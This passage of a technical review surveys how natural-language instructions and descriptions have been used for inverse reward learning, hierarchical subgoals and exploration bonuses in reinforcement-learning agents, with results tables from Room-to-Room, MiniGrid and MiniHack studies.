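where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely. The softmax over actions that the Cleanup World researchers used does not have this property. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The softmax gives the separate road 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

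Learning means choosing the reward that makes the demonstrated paths most probable. The logarithm of p(ζ) is R(ζ) − log Z. The gradient of the first term depends on the demonstrated path, and that of log Z is an average over all the paths the model expects. For a reward r with parameters θ, the gradient is

Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions. ρ_D is how often the demonstrations visit a state and take an action there, and ρ_θ is how often the best policy for the current reward does so. Each update therefore raises the reward for state-action pairs that are more frequent in the demonstrations than under that policy, and lowers it for those that are less frequent.

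Suppose a robot in a hall can go to the kitchen or the bathroom, and every demonstration of "go to the kitchen" ends in the kitchen. Both rooms start with a reward of 0, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first update adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the kitchen's reward and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to the bathroom's. This raises the kitchen's probability to 0.73, so the next update changes each reward by only 0.27 and raises the probability to 0.82.

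Computing ρ_θ takes the most work. The program has to find the policy for the current reward and then calculate where that policy leads, and both steps use the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues had these because they studied taxi drivers on a known road network around Pittsburgh. Their reward was a weighted sum of road features such as speed and number of lanes. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for the softmax over actions and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it by backpropagating the difference in visits.

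### A reward that reads a command and an image

Fu and colleagues gave such a network a command as a second input, a method they call language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). Their agent moves through simulated houses on a grid and sees four small images, one for each compass direction. Each pixel holds one of 61 class labels supplied by the simulator, so the network does not have to learn what a cup looks like. The commands come from two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y".

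A recurrent network encodes the command as a vector of 32 numbers, and an image network encodes the four views as another. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and a final layer computes the reward from the product. If one entry of the image vector responds to cups, the command can determine whether that entry affects the reward.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its command and ten demonstrations.
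2. It calculates the optimal policy for the current reward exactly, using the full map of the house, and then how often that policy visits each state.
3. It updates the network with the gradient above.

Only the second step needs the map. The reward depends on what the agent sees, so the network can also score behaviour in an unmapped house. The agent would learn a new policy there by trial and error, using the network's rewards.

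Fu and colleagues apply to images the argument for transfer that MacGlashan and colleagues had made for Cleanup World. To reward "go to the fruit bowl", the network only has to recognise a fruit bowl, and the agent works out the way there separately in each house. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy trained directly on commands is better when there is no time to train in the new house or training there is unsafe.

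They tested the argument on 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. Some test tasks combined objects and locations in new ways in familiar houses, and others took place in new houses. For comparison, they trained a policy to copy the optimal action probabilities. They also tested AGILE, the classifier trained against the agent, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. As an upper bound, they fitted the reward network directly to the true reward. In the table of success rates, "Exact" means that a planner with the map computed the policy from the learned reward, and "DQN" means that a deep Q-network had to learn the policy by acting.

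| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL, exact | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL, exact | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| LC-RL, DQN | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| LC-RL, DQN with shaping | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Fitted to true reward, exact | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Fitted to true reward, DQN | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
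| Fitted to true reward, DQN with shaping | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |

With an exact planner, the learned reward transferred better than the copied policy, succeeding about four times as often in new houses. It also beat GAIL in new houses, though GAIL had matched it on the training tasks. But the planner had a map of the new house and the copied policy didn't. When the agent had to learn by acting, as the researchers propose for unmapped houses, LC-RL succeeded in 8.0% of new-house tasks and the copied policy in 8.5%.

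DQN did as badly on the training tasks, so poor transfer doesn't explain the failure. The rewards were too sparse for an agent that explores at random, and even a network fitted to the true reward gave a success rate of only 9.2%. Fu and colleagues therefore added potential-based shaping, using the optimal value function as the potential, which requires the map to compute. This raised the success rate to 57.5% for the network fitted to the true reward, but to only 14.9% for LC-RL. They attribute the gap to small spurious bumps in the rewards learned by IRL. A bump in a hallway doesn't change the best path as long as the reward at the goal is much larger, so training can leave it in place. But an agent that has never reached the goal can learn only from the bumps.

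The copied policy was also a weak baseline. It had the same architecture as the reward network, with inputs for the agent's orientation and whether it was holding the object, but no memory of earlier views. Four images of a bedroom don't show where the kitchen is. A policy with memory might have explored more sensibly, so the 8.5% may underestimate what policies can do.

On "move X to Y" tasks, the learned reward function also tended to reward the agent for reaching Y without putting the object down. A planner that maximizes this false positive reward will carry the object to Y and keep holding it.

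### Scoring a path by the instruction it suggests

The instructions in the Room-to-Room dataset are closer to what a person would say to a robot at home than template commands in labelled images are. The dataset has 7,189 paths through 90 real buildings, including homes, offices and churches, and the agent sees the buildings as panoramic photographs. Mechanical Turk workers wrote three instructions for each path, averaging 29 words each. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the path. Some test paths are in the training buildings ("seen") and others are in buildings the agent has never entered ("unseen").

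A reward for success doesn't measure whether the agent followed the route described in the instruction. An agent can earn it by reaching the right spot by accident, or miss it by following every step but stopping slightly early. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) added a second reward from a network called the matching critic. The critic calculates the probability of each word of the instruction given the path the agent took, and the reward is the probability of the whole instruction, normalized by its length. If the instruction mentions stairs and the path never passes any, "stairs" gets a low probability and the reward falls.

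The researchers trained the critic on the human instructions and their paths, then froze it. The agent first learned by copying demonstrations, then trained on the critic's reward, with a weight of 2, plus a reward from the simulator. The simulator's reward for each move was the reduction in distance to the target in metres, and stopping within 3 metres earned 1. This distance reward is nearly potential-based but omits the discount factor of 0.95, so moving 2 metres closer and back again gives a discounted return of 2 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.1. Paths had at most ten moves, so this flaw probably did little harm.

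The critic's own contribution was small:

| Training | Success, seen buildings | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 66.9% | 37.7% |
| Plus simulator's reward | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| Plus matching critic | 67.4% | 42.5% |

The critic added 1.9 points in unseen buildings and nothing in seen ones, but the researchers don't report how much these figures vary between training runs. They note in their supplement that training on the critic's reward alone was unstable. The full system reached 43.1% on the official test set, compared with 35.0% for the previous best method without an exhaustive search, but most of that gain came from parts of the design other than the critic.

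The critic was more useful where the simulator's reward was missing. Wang and colleagues let the agent practise in the unseen buildings with instructions but without targets or demonstrations. It tried each instruction ten times, kept the path that the critic scored highest, and learned to imitate it. Success in the unseen validation buildings rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. The researchers warn that this result is not comparable with those from the standard test, which forbids practice. They report in the abstract that the gap between seen and unseen buildings narrowed from 30.7 to 11.7 points, but the 30.7 comes from a simpler model, and their own agent's gap before practice was 24.9 points.

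The critic's score did not reliably show whether the agent had stopped in the right place. One agent went down the stairs and turned as instructed, but stopped 5.5 metres from the laundry room, its target. The critic gave it 0.54, slightly more than the 0.53 it gave another agent that had followed its instruction perfectly. Most of the words in the first agent's instruction describe the earlier part of the path, which the agent got right, so missing the laundry room hardly lowers the score.

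### Inventing instructions for the agent's own paths

The simulator's reward in that work depends on the position of the target. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, wanted to do without it and without a map, and to learn from human instructions. They started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a classifier and a policy against each other as GAIL does. The classifier in AIRL has a special form:

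D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a move comes from a demonstration, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy makes that move. When the policy matches the demonstrations, the best classifier outputs D = 0.5 for every move. In GAIL, this output gives no information about which moves were good, but here it means that exp(f) equals π(a | s). A move the expert makes 80% of the time therefore has f = ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one it makes 20% of the time has f = −1.61.

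The method also splits f into a reward and a potential-based shaping term:

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Without the split, the learned reward can include cues that hold only in the training environment. If the kitchen is always east of the hall during training, a reward for stepping east explains the demonstrations but fails in a house where the kitchen is to the west. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, calls a reward disentangled if it leads to optimal behaviour even when the environment's dynamics change.

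Zhou and Small added the instruction to the inputs of g and h, and trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. This basic version hardly improved on copying demonstrations, with 30.8% success in unseen buildings against 30.0%. They then trained a generator that reads a path and writes an instruction for it. A random vector among its inputs makes it produce different instructions for the same path. They used it in three ways:

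- Expert goal relabelling writes two more instructions for every demonstrated path.
- Hindsight goal relabelling describes the path the agent actually took. If the agent was told to go to the bedroom and ended up in the kitchen, the path becomes a positive example for the classifier, paired with an instruction to go to the kitchen.
- Hindsight goal sampling sends the agent out to follow the invented instructions. The generator describes the resulting paths in turn, and the cycle continues.

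The generator writes fluent sentences but sometimes leaves out details. For a path through a bedroom into a bathroom, it wrote directions to the bathroom that didn't mention the bedroom.

The effects of the additions depended on how they were combined. In seen buildings, the basic version succeeded 44.9% of the time, and all three additions together raised this to 53.0%. Hindsight goal relabelling alone lowered the rate to 42.7%, because the generated sentences appeared only among the positive examples, so the classifier learned to recognise them and rewarded any behaviour paired with them. When Zhou and Small also trained the policy on its own relabelled paths, success fell to 10.1%. Combining hindsight goal relabelling with expert goal relabelling gave 50.4%, because generated sentences then appeared among both the positive and negative examples.

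The main results are averages over eight runs:

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| LC-RL, adapted | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Basic version | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| With all three additions | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| With further training in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1% |

The LC-RL row is not a fair test of Fu and colleagues' method. Exact planning was impractical in Zhou and Small's setting, so they replaced it with AIRL and SAC. The resulting baseline differed from the basic version of their own method only in how the network combined the instruction with the state.

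For the last row, the agent had neither demonstrations nor instructions in the new buildings. A policy trained to copy human-like routes without instructions collected 15,000 paths there. The generator described each path, and the program treated the pairs as demonstrations. When the paths came from random wandering instead, the rate was only 34.7%, slightly worse than with no further training.

### How much of the reward carried over

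These experiments tested transfer differently because they kept different things fixed when the agent entered a new building. Fu and colleagues tested it directly by freezing the reward and computing a new policy from it, and the reward transferred only when a map was available. Wang and colleagues froze the critic and used it to improve an already competent agent. Their result is good evidence that a score learned in some buildings can rank paths in others, although the agent's ten attempts were probably sensible to begin with.

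Zhou and Small didn't test a frozen reward. Their 35.7% comes from moving a policy to the new buildings unchanged, and their 49.1% from retraining both the policy and the classifier there. These results show that learning a reward can produce a better policy and that invented instructions help an agent adapt. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that their reward would transfer by itself. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) note that earlier methods for learning rewards independent of the dynamics rely on strict assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state, whereas Zhou and Small's g also depends on the action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the choice of policy algorithm as a further condition and favours combining PPO with SAC. Zhou and Small used only SAC.

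Training a new policy also takes many interactions. Zhou and Small's further training used a million across 11 buildings, or about 91,000 per building. If each were a single move and a real robot needed ten seconds for it, that would be ten and a half days of nonstop driving in every new building. The resulting policy can follow many instructions, whereas LC-RL needs a new policy for every command. Producing one takes little work for a planner with a map but a lot for an agent without one.

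The demonstrations took little human effort only because programs generated them. Fu and colleagues computed ten for each of 1,004 training tasks from the true reward, and the Room-to-Room paths are shortest routes that the simulator computed between two points. People wrote the 21,567 Room-to-Room instructions. Without a simulator, someone would also have to steer the robot along every path, which in the LC-RL setting would mean about 10,000 demonstrations for 14 kinds of object.

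## Instructions as subgoals in hierarchical agents, 2017–2020

With the reward function that Fu and colleagues learned, an agent had to learn a new policy for every command. A hierarchical agent can reuse what it has learned because it splits the work between two policies. The high-level policy chooses a subgoal, and the low-level policy pursues it for several steps before the high-level policy chooses the next one. This makes exploration much easier. For example, if an agent has 40 actions and a subgoal lasts five steps, there are 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible action sequences per subgoal, but the high-level policy may have only 80 subgoals to choose from.

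The designer of a hierarchical agent can express a subgoal as a complete state, such as the coordinates of every object, or as a sentence, such as "the red ball is to the right of the purple ball". Most of the coordinates in a complete state usually don't matter, whereas the sentence is short and true in many states. A person can also read it to find out what the agent was trying to do. Sentences are compositional, so a low-level policy that has learned "red", "ball" and "behind" from other sentences may be able to follow a new combination of them.

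### Shared names without meanings

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) showed how much an agent can gain from just the names of the steps in a task. For each task, a person writes a policy sketch, a list of named steps. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives two examples from a game modelled on Minecraft. The sketch for making planks could be "get wood, use workbench", and the one for making sticks "get wood, use toolshed". The agent isn't told what "get wood" means and is rewarded only for the finished item.

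Each name in a sketch has its own small neural network, called a subpolicy, which can choose an ordinary action or stop. The agent runs the network for "get wood" until it stops, then runs the network for the next name. When the agent earns a reward, training reinforces the actions chosen by every network that took part. The network for "get wood" therefore learns from the rewards for both planks and sticks, since both tasks require collecting wood. The names serve only as labels, so replacing "get wood" with "b₁" in every sketch would not change the result.

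Training began with the shortest sketches and moved on to longer ones once the agent did well on every current task. The table shows how often agents completed tasks in the crafting game. The researchers held out two four-step tasks and tested them both with and without a sketch. Without a sketch, the agent had to find a useful order of subpolicies by trial and error.

| Method | Training tasks | Held-out tasks with sketch | Held-out tasks without sketch |
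|---|---|---|---|
| One network per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | – |
| Separate policy for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic, which discovers its own skills | 47% | – | 42% |

The network that read the whole sketch had the same information as the modular agent but could not use it on new tasks, so the gain came from sharing subpolicies between tasks. But the modular agent treats every subtask name as separate, so learning "get wood" does not help it learn "get iron", even though both names contain "get".

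### Relabelling a failure with a sentence

A low-level policy that reads the words could use that overlap, but it needs a reward for each instruction, and an untrained agent almost never carries out an instruction. Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, reduces this problem by replacing the original goal with whatever goal the agent reached, the kind of relabelling that Zhou and Small later used. If a robot was supposed to reach point A and ended up at point B, the program replaces A with B in its records. This is easy when goals are positions, but when goals are sentences, someone has to put into words what the agent did.

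Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, call this someone a teacher. Their main test environment was a room from the shooter game Doom, which the agent saw in the first person. In their example, the instruction is "Go to the armor", but the agent reaches a blue torch. Suppose this took three moves:

1. The program stores the three moves with the instruction "Go to the armor" and a reward of 0.
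2. The teacher describes the result as "Go to blue torch". The program stores the same moves again with this instruction and a reward of 1 for the last move.
3. The teacher names an object that the agent did not reach, such as a green pillar. The program stores the moves a third time, with that instruction and a reward of 0.

If all value estimates start at zero, training on the failed attempt under its original instruction leaves them at zero. The relabelled copy contains a reward that Q-learning can propagate from the last move to the earlier ones. This works because Q-learning's updates don't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing when it made the move.

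In a room with seven objects, agents with a teacher reached the right one 80% of the time, while agents trained with DQN alone did so 8% of the time. With five objects, the rates were 83% and 73% after 16 million frames, so relabelling helped most where the agent rarely succeeded by chance. Each figure is the average of only two training runs.

The researchers also replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code. The codes worked as well as words on instructions with one target, but when instructions joined two targets with "and", agents succeeded 24% of the time with codes and 97% with words. Agents that read the words also followed 83% of the two-target instructions they had never seen.

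The teacher was a program that read the game's internal state. It could stop after the first 1% of training frames and the agent still learned about as well, which suggests that a person might be able to do the teaching instead. It also helped to have the teacher describe bad outcomes. In a grid world with lava, one version of the teacher described a fall into red lava as a success at "Reach red lava". In the harder of two grids, agents with this teacher reached 80% success, against 63% for agents whose teacher described only desirable results. The lava descriptions probably taught the agents how to steer towards a named place, and the real task never instructed them to enter the lava.

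### One policy that instructs another

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) used a similar kind of relabelling to train the lower half of a hierarchical agent. The agent acts on a simulated surface with five objects, pushing one object at a time in one of eight directions. Each instruction is a statement about a pair of objects that the agent should make true, phrased as a question, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?"

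The researchers trained the two policies separately. The low-level policy came first:

1. The program picks a statement that is currently false, and the agent starts pushing objects. It earns 1 when the statement becomes true, and then gets a new one.
2. After every push, the program lists all the statements that the push has turned from false to true. It stores the push again with each of these as the instruction and a reward of 1.
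3. It also stores earlier pushes with statements that became true later in the episode, and pays them a reward discounted by the number of steps in between. A push three steps before the event gets 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy with hindsight instruction relabelling, and it learned poorly without it. The high-level policy then learned to choose from a list of 80 instructions, and the low-level policy carried out each one for five steps. The high-level policy was rewarded only for the complete task, such as lining up the balls by colour.

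Each statement came with a small hand-written program that decided whether it was true by checking the simulator's record of which objects were to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind each other. These checks were the main bottleneck in computing time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models for image captioning and question answering could replace them.

To test whether the wording helped the low-level policy, the researchers compared it with a policy that received each instruction as a vector of numbers, computed by another network so that the original sentence could be recovered exactly. The table gives the average number of instructions completed in 100 steps. In the random split, the new instructions were a random 30% of the 600. In the "red" split, they were all those with "red" in their first half.

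| Input | Random split: training | Random split: new | "Red" split: training | "Red" split: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in order | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Vectors | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The policy that read words kept about 40% of its performance when "red" moved to a new position, far more than chance. The researchers conclude that compositionality is critical. The comparison only partly supports this, because the vectors came from a network trained to reproduce sentences, and that training did not reward arranging them in a way that suits pushing objects.

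Arbitrary codes did at least as well as words when there were few instructions. When each of the 600 instructions had up to 20 codes, to imitate paraphrases, the agent learned much more slowly. The agent that read words learned faster as real paraphrases raised the number of instructions above 10,000. An agent that ignored word order improved faster at first but levelled off at completing about eight instructions per episode.

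The complete agent solved all three main tasks. A single policy without a hierarchy solved two, and two other hierarchical methods solved none. One of them, HIRO, used the target positions of all the objects as subgoals, so it is the closest comparison between sentences and states as subgoals. But neither hierarchical method had the programs that checked hundreds of statements during training, and the researchers concede that it is hard to compare hierarchical methods on equal terms. The tasks also suited the instructions. The arrangement task, for example, consisted of ten conditions such as "red ball to the right of purple ball", the same kind of relation that the instructions describe.

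The high-level policy treated the 80 sentences as unrelated options, so it made no use of language. In a preliminary experiment, a version that generated its own sentences did about as well as one that chose from a list.

Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on the crafting game, where it needed much less practice than policy sketches did. However, it received a reward for completing each step, which policy sketches were designed not to need.

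### Learning to describe what happened

The teacher in ACTRCE and the statement checks in Jiang and colleagues' environment relied on programs that could read the simulator's state. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) instead trained a network to write the descriptions. When the agent succeeds, the environment's reward confirms that the final state matches the instruction, so the network learns to map that state to that instruction. When the agent fails, the network describes the final state, and that description replaces the episode's original instruction.

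The experiments used a grid room with ten objects, where instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" name up to four attributes. The program started relabelling after 1,000 successes, when the network described about 18% of unseen cases correctly. Better descriptions led to more successes, which gave the network more pairs to learn from. After five million steps, its descriptions were right 78% of the time. An agent with a perfect describer soon fetched the correct object 40% of the time, and the agent with the learned describer came close, while plain DQN was still at about 10%.

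Before this test, the researchers measured how much wrong descriptions matter by adding errors to a perfect describer's output. When each attribute had a 50% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of full descriptions were correct, yet the agent kept 80% of its performance. When that chance was 80%, almost no full description was correct, but the agent still did better than DQN alone. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the meaning of the words, probably from practice at walking up to objects and picking them up.

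The paper is inconsistent about the reward for an episode relabelled with a wrong description. According to the abstract, a relabelled episode gets a positive reward. A wrong description would then produce a false positive, and the researchers' claim that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged would hold only for correct descriptions. The pseudo-code instead calculates the reward for the new instruction with a reward function. *ETHER* (2023), which restates the algorithm, notes that this function relies on an oracle or learned test of whether a state satisfies a goal. In that case wrong descriptions get no reward, but the method needs a way to check any sentence the network might write.

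The method needs some initial successes. The agent in this room could get them by picking up objects at random, but in a task like Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a reward, there would be nothing to learn from. The network also can't write instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball", because it sees one final state at a time.

### Inventing new goals

An agent that relabels its failures practises only goals it has already reached by accident. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that makes up further goals by recombining phrases. It acts in a two-dimensional world with three objects at a time. It can grasp objects, make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and make plants grow by bringing them water. The environment gives no rewards. After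 each episode, a simulated caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, for example "grasp red lion", and each description becomes a goal the agent can choose later.

IMAGINE treats two words as interchangeable if they occur in sentences that are otherwise identical. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable. If "grasp green tree" is also a known goal, IMAGINE can then generate the goal "grow green tree".

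No one has described that outcome to the agent, so it needs its own way to judge success. It trains a goal classifier on the caregiver's descriptions, using the goals the caregiver mentioned as positive examples and the other known goals as negative ones. The classifier evaluates each object separately and outputs success if any of them satisfies the goal, so what it learns about one object can carry over to others. The agent also uses the classifier to relabel its past behaviour with the known or invented goals that behaviour satisfied.

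The caregiver never mentioned growing plants. Before the agents began to invent goals, they brought plants food and water equally often, as they had learned to do with animals. Afterwards they brought more water. The classifier rewarded them only for using water, presumably because it had learned to recognise growth itself, so its rewards could correct a policy that had generalised wrongly.

On goals that the caregiver never described, agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time and agents that did not 51%. Other versions of the agent show what this gain depended on:

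- With a policy that processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object, success was 15% with invented goals and 17% without.
- Only 45% of the goals from the word-swapping rule were achievable (others included "grow red lamp"), yet the agent did about as well as one with a perfect list of new goals. When the researchers lowered this share further, the gain in success on new goals disappeared, although the agent still explored more.
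- A rule that produced fewer of the test goals still helped, including on similar goals that it had not produced.
- Random sequences of known words did not improve success on new goals. The gain therefore did not come simply from training on more sentences.

The agent also needed less feedback. When the caregiver was present in a random 10% of episodes, agents that invented goals matched agents that didn't invent goals but had feedback in every episode. When the same amount of feedback came in the first 10% of training instead, the agents that invented goals did better than the agents with feedback in every episode.

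The caregiver also arranged the scene. Before each episode, the agent announced its goal, and the caregiver added the required object, along with food or water if the goal was to grow something. An agent in an ordinary house would have to find these things first.

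## Descriptions as a guide to exploration, 2017–2022

IMAGINE invented goals for an agent that had no task. An agent that has a task but rarely earns a reward for it must also choose what to try. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups guided this choice with descriptions of states and actions instead of instructions.

### Paying for novelty

The simplest intrinsic reward for novelty counts visits:

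b(s) = 1/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent gets less and less reward for returning to familiar states.

This works badly when states differ in ways that don't matter. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, recall the standard example of a television showing random static. Every frame is new, so the bonus stays at 1 and the agent never leaves. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, give the example of kitchens whose appliances have different colours.

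Frames of TV static differ from one another, but a person would probably describe them all as "a TV with no signal". An agent can therefore base its exploration bonus on how often it has seen a description instead of a state. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) defines this bonus as 1/√N(ψ(s)), where ψ extracts the text message from the state and N counts how often that message has appeared. If every frame of static had the same message, the bonus would fall to 0.1 after a hundred frames.

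A description can also leave out too much. If a game prints the same message at every wall, an agent that counts only messages earns no exploration reward for finding a new corridor.

### Advice from descriptions in Frogger

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used descriptions to influence which actions the agent tries, without changing its rewards. Their method has four steps:

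1. People play a game and describe each action, for example "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me".
2. A pair of recurrent networks learns to translate each sentence into the state and action it describes.
3. When an agent later learns on a new map, the program searches the stored sentences for the one that best fits the current state and some available action. Given that sentence, the networks assign a probability to every action.
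4. The program multiplies these probabilities by those from the agent's own Q-values and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

A temperature τ controls how much the advice counts. Suppose the networks give moving up three times the probability of moving left. With τ at 0.5, the advice becomes 90% for up and 10% for left, and an agent whose Q-values do not yet favour either move goes up 90% of the time. The temperature rises during training. With τ at 5, the advice is only 55% to 45%, so an agent whose own estimates favour left by 80% to 20% goes left about 76% of the time. The influence of bad advice therefore fades, and the goal of Q-learning is still the best policy for the original rewards.

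Harrison and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Frogger, in which the agent must cross rows of moving obstacles. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the top, −10 for dying and −1 for any other move. The training data came from one map, and the tests used three others, on which each space had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of holding an obstacle, depending on the map. In a harder version of each test, every action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a different one.

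The experiments compared agents that used language with plain Q-learning and with an agent that used the same recorded states and actions as advice, but without the sentences. The agents with language learned much faster than both on the normal maps and also did better on the harder versions. On the 50% map, they were the only ones to converge within 25,000 episodes.

The researchers conclude that language provided knowledge that the recordings alone did not. But only the language agents had a neural network that could generalise from the recorded states to similar ones. A comparison with a network trained to predict the action directly from the state would have shown how much the sentences added.

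The researchers also simulated careless teachers who described the wrong thing 20% or 40% of the time. On two of the three normal maps, the agent given more wrong descriptions learned better. The researchers suspect that the errors kept the network from overfitting, but the result also suggests that the accuracy of the descriptions did not limit the agent. Harrison later co-wrote *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), which tested a system with generated advice on a version of Frogger that the agent saw as images.

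### Two methods that reward exploration without language

Harrison and colleagues did not compare their agents with any that earned novelty bonuses, so their results don't show whether language beats other ways of exploring. Mu and colleagues focused on this comparison. They took two strong exploration methods that use no language and built a version of each that uses language.

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which a teacher network picks a square on a grid and a student policy earns a reward for changing what is on it, for example by walking there or opening a door. The teacher earns 0.7 if the student needs at least t\* steps, and −0.3 if it needs fewer or never succeeds. Whenever the student reaches the goal in at least t\* steps ten times in a row, t\* rises by one, so the teacher has to find harder goals.

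The second is NovelD, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*. It pays the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory:

r = max(novelty(sₜ) − α × novelty(sₜ₋₁), 0)

The agent receives this reward only on its first visit to a state in each episode. Random network distillation measures novelty by training a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and using the prediction error as the score. The error shrinks as states become familiar. Suppose a corridor has a novelty of 0.2, the room behind a door has 0.9, and α is 1. Stepping through the door earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and a further step inside the room earns nothing because the novelty stays the same. Stepping back and forth through the door earns nothing more, since only the first visit counts.

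### Goals and novelty over game messages

In L-AMIGo, the language version of AMIGo, the teacher proposes a message such as "go to the red door", and the student earns its reward when the environment produces exactly that message. The teacher starts with no messages to propose and adds each new one that the student triggers.

Some messages make no sense as goals in some episodes. For example, the maze may not contain a red door. L-AMIGo therefore gives the teacher a second network, which estimates whether a goal is achievable. This network learns by predicting, from the start of an episode, the first message that the student will trigger. Suppose the teacher's preferences are 0.5 for the red door, 0.3 for the blue door and 0.2 for the key, and the second network estimates their achievability at 0.02, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying each preference by the matching estimate and rescaling gives 3%,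 73% and 24%, so the teacher will usually propose the blue door.

L-NovelD keeps the original bonus and adds a second that applies the same formula to messages. The agent gets a large bonus the first time it sees "you kill the minotaur!" and almost none for walking into a wall for the thousandth time. The original bonus is still necessary because messages can be far apart. When Mu and colleagues removed it, the agent did worse in every environment.

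### Results on thirteen tasks

Six of the tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. In the KeyCorridor tasks, the agent has to find a key in one of several rooms, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a ball. BabyAI supplied 652 possible messages, and a successful run needs 6 to 12 of them.

The other seven tasks came from MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. In one, the agent has to find a magic wand, pick it up, choose to zap, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur. Agents that have solved this task encounter about 60 different messages, of which only 5 to 10 are needed. The rest include "that is a silly thing to zap".

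The table gives the average reward over the middle half of the runs, with five runs per task. A score of 1 is close to perfect.

| Tasks | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MiniHack | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| All 13 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Overall, L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than AMIGo, and L-NovelD scored 85% higher than NovelD. The gains were largest in big environments, which have many more places than small ones but hardly any more messages. As the KeyCorridor rooms got larger, NovelD's score fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and then to 0, while L-NovelD's stayed at about 0.9. On the hard version of the wand task, neither original method learned anything, while the language versions scored 0.85 and 0.75, although some of their runs also failed. None of the four methods solved the hardest MiniHack task.

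Part of the 85% may come from an unfavourable setting of the NovelD baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that their own agents solved the largest of these KeyCorridor tasks within 40 million steps, whereas Mu and colleagues' version scored 0 there. The two groups used different learning algorithms and defined a "first visit" differently. Zhang and colleagues counted what the agent observed, and Mu and colleagues counted its position on the grid. Under Mu and colleagues' definition, an agent gets no bonus for returning to a familiar square with the key in hand. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) points out that the choice of what to count can have a large effect on performance.

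The MiniGrid agents also couldn't read the messages; the messages affected only their bonuses. When Mu and colleagues gave all of these agents the messages as input, the original methods improved too, and the overall gains fell to 23% and 46%. The gains remained statistically significant.

### What the messages contributed

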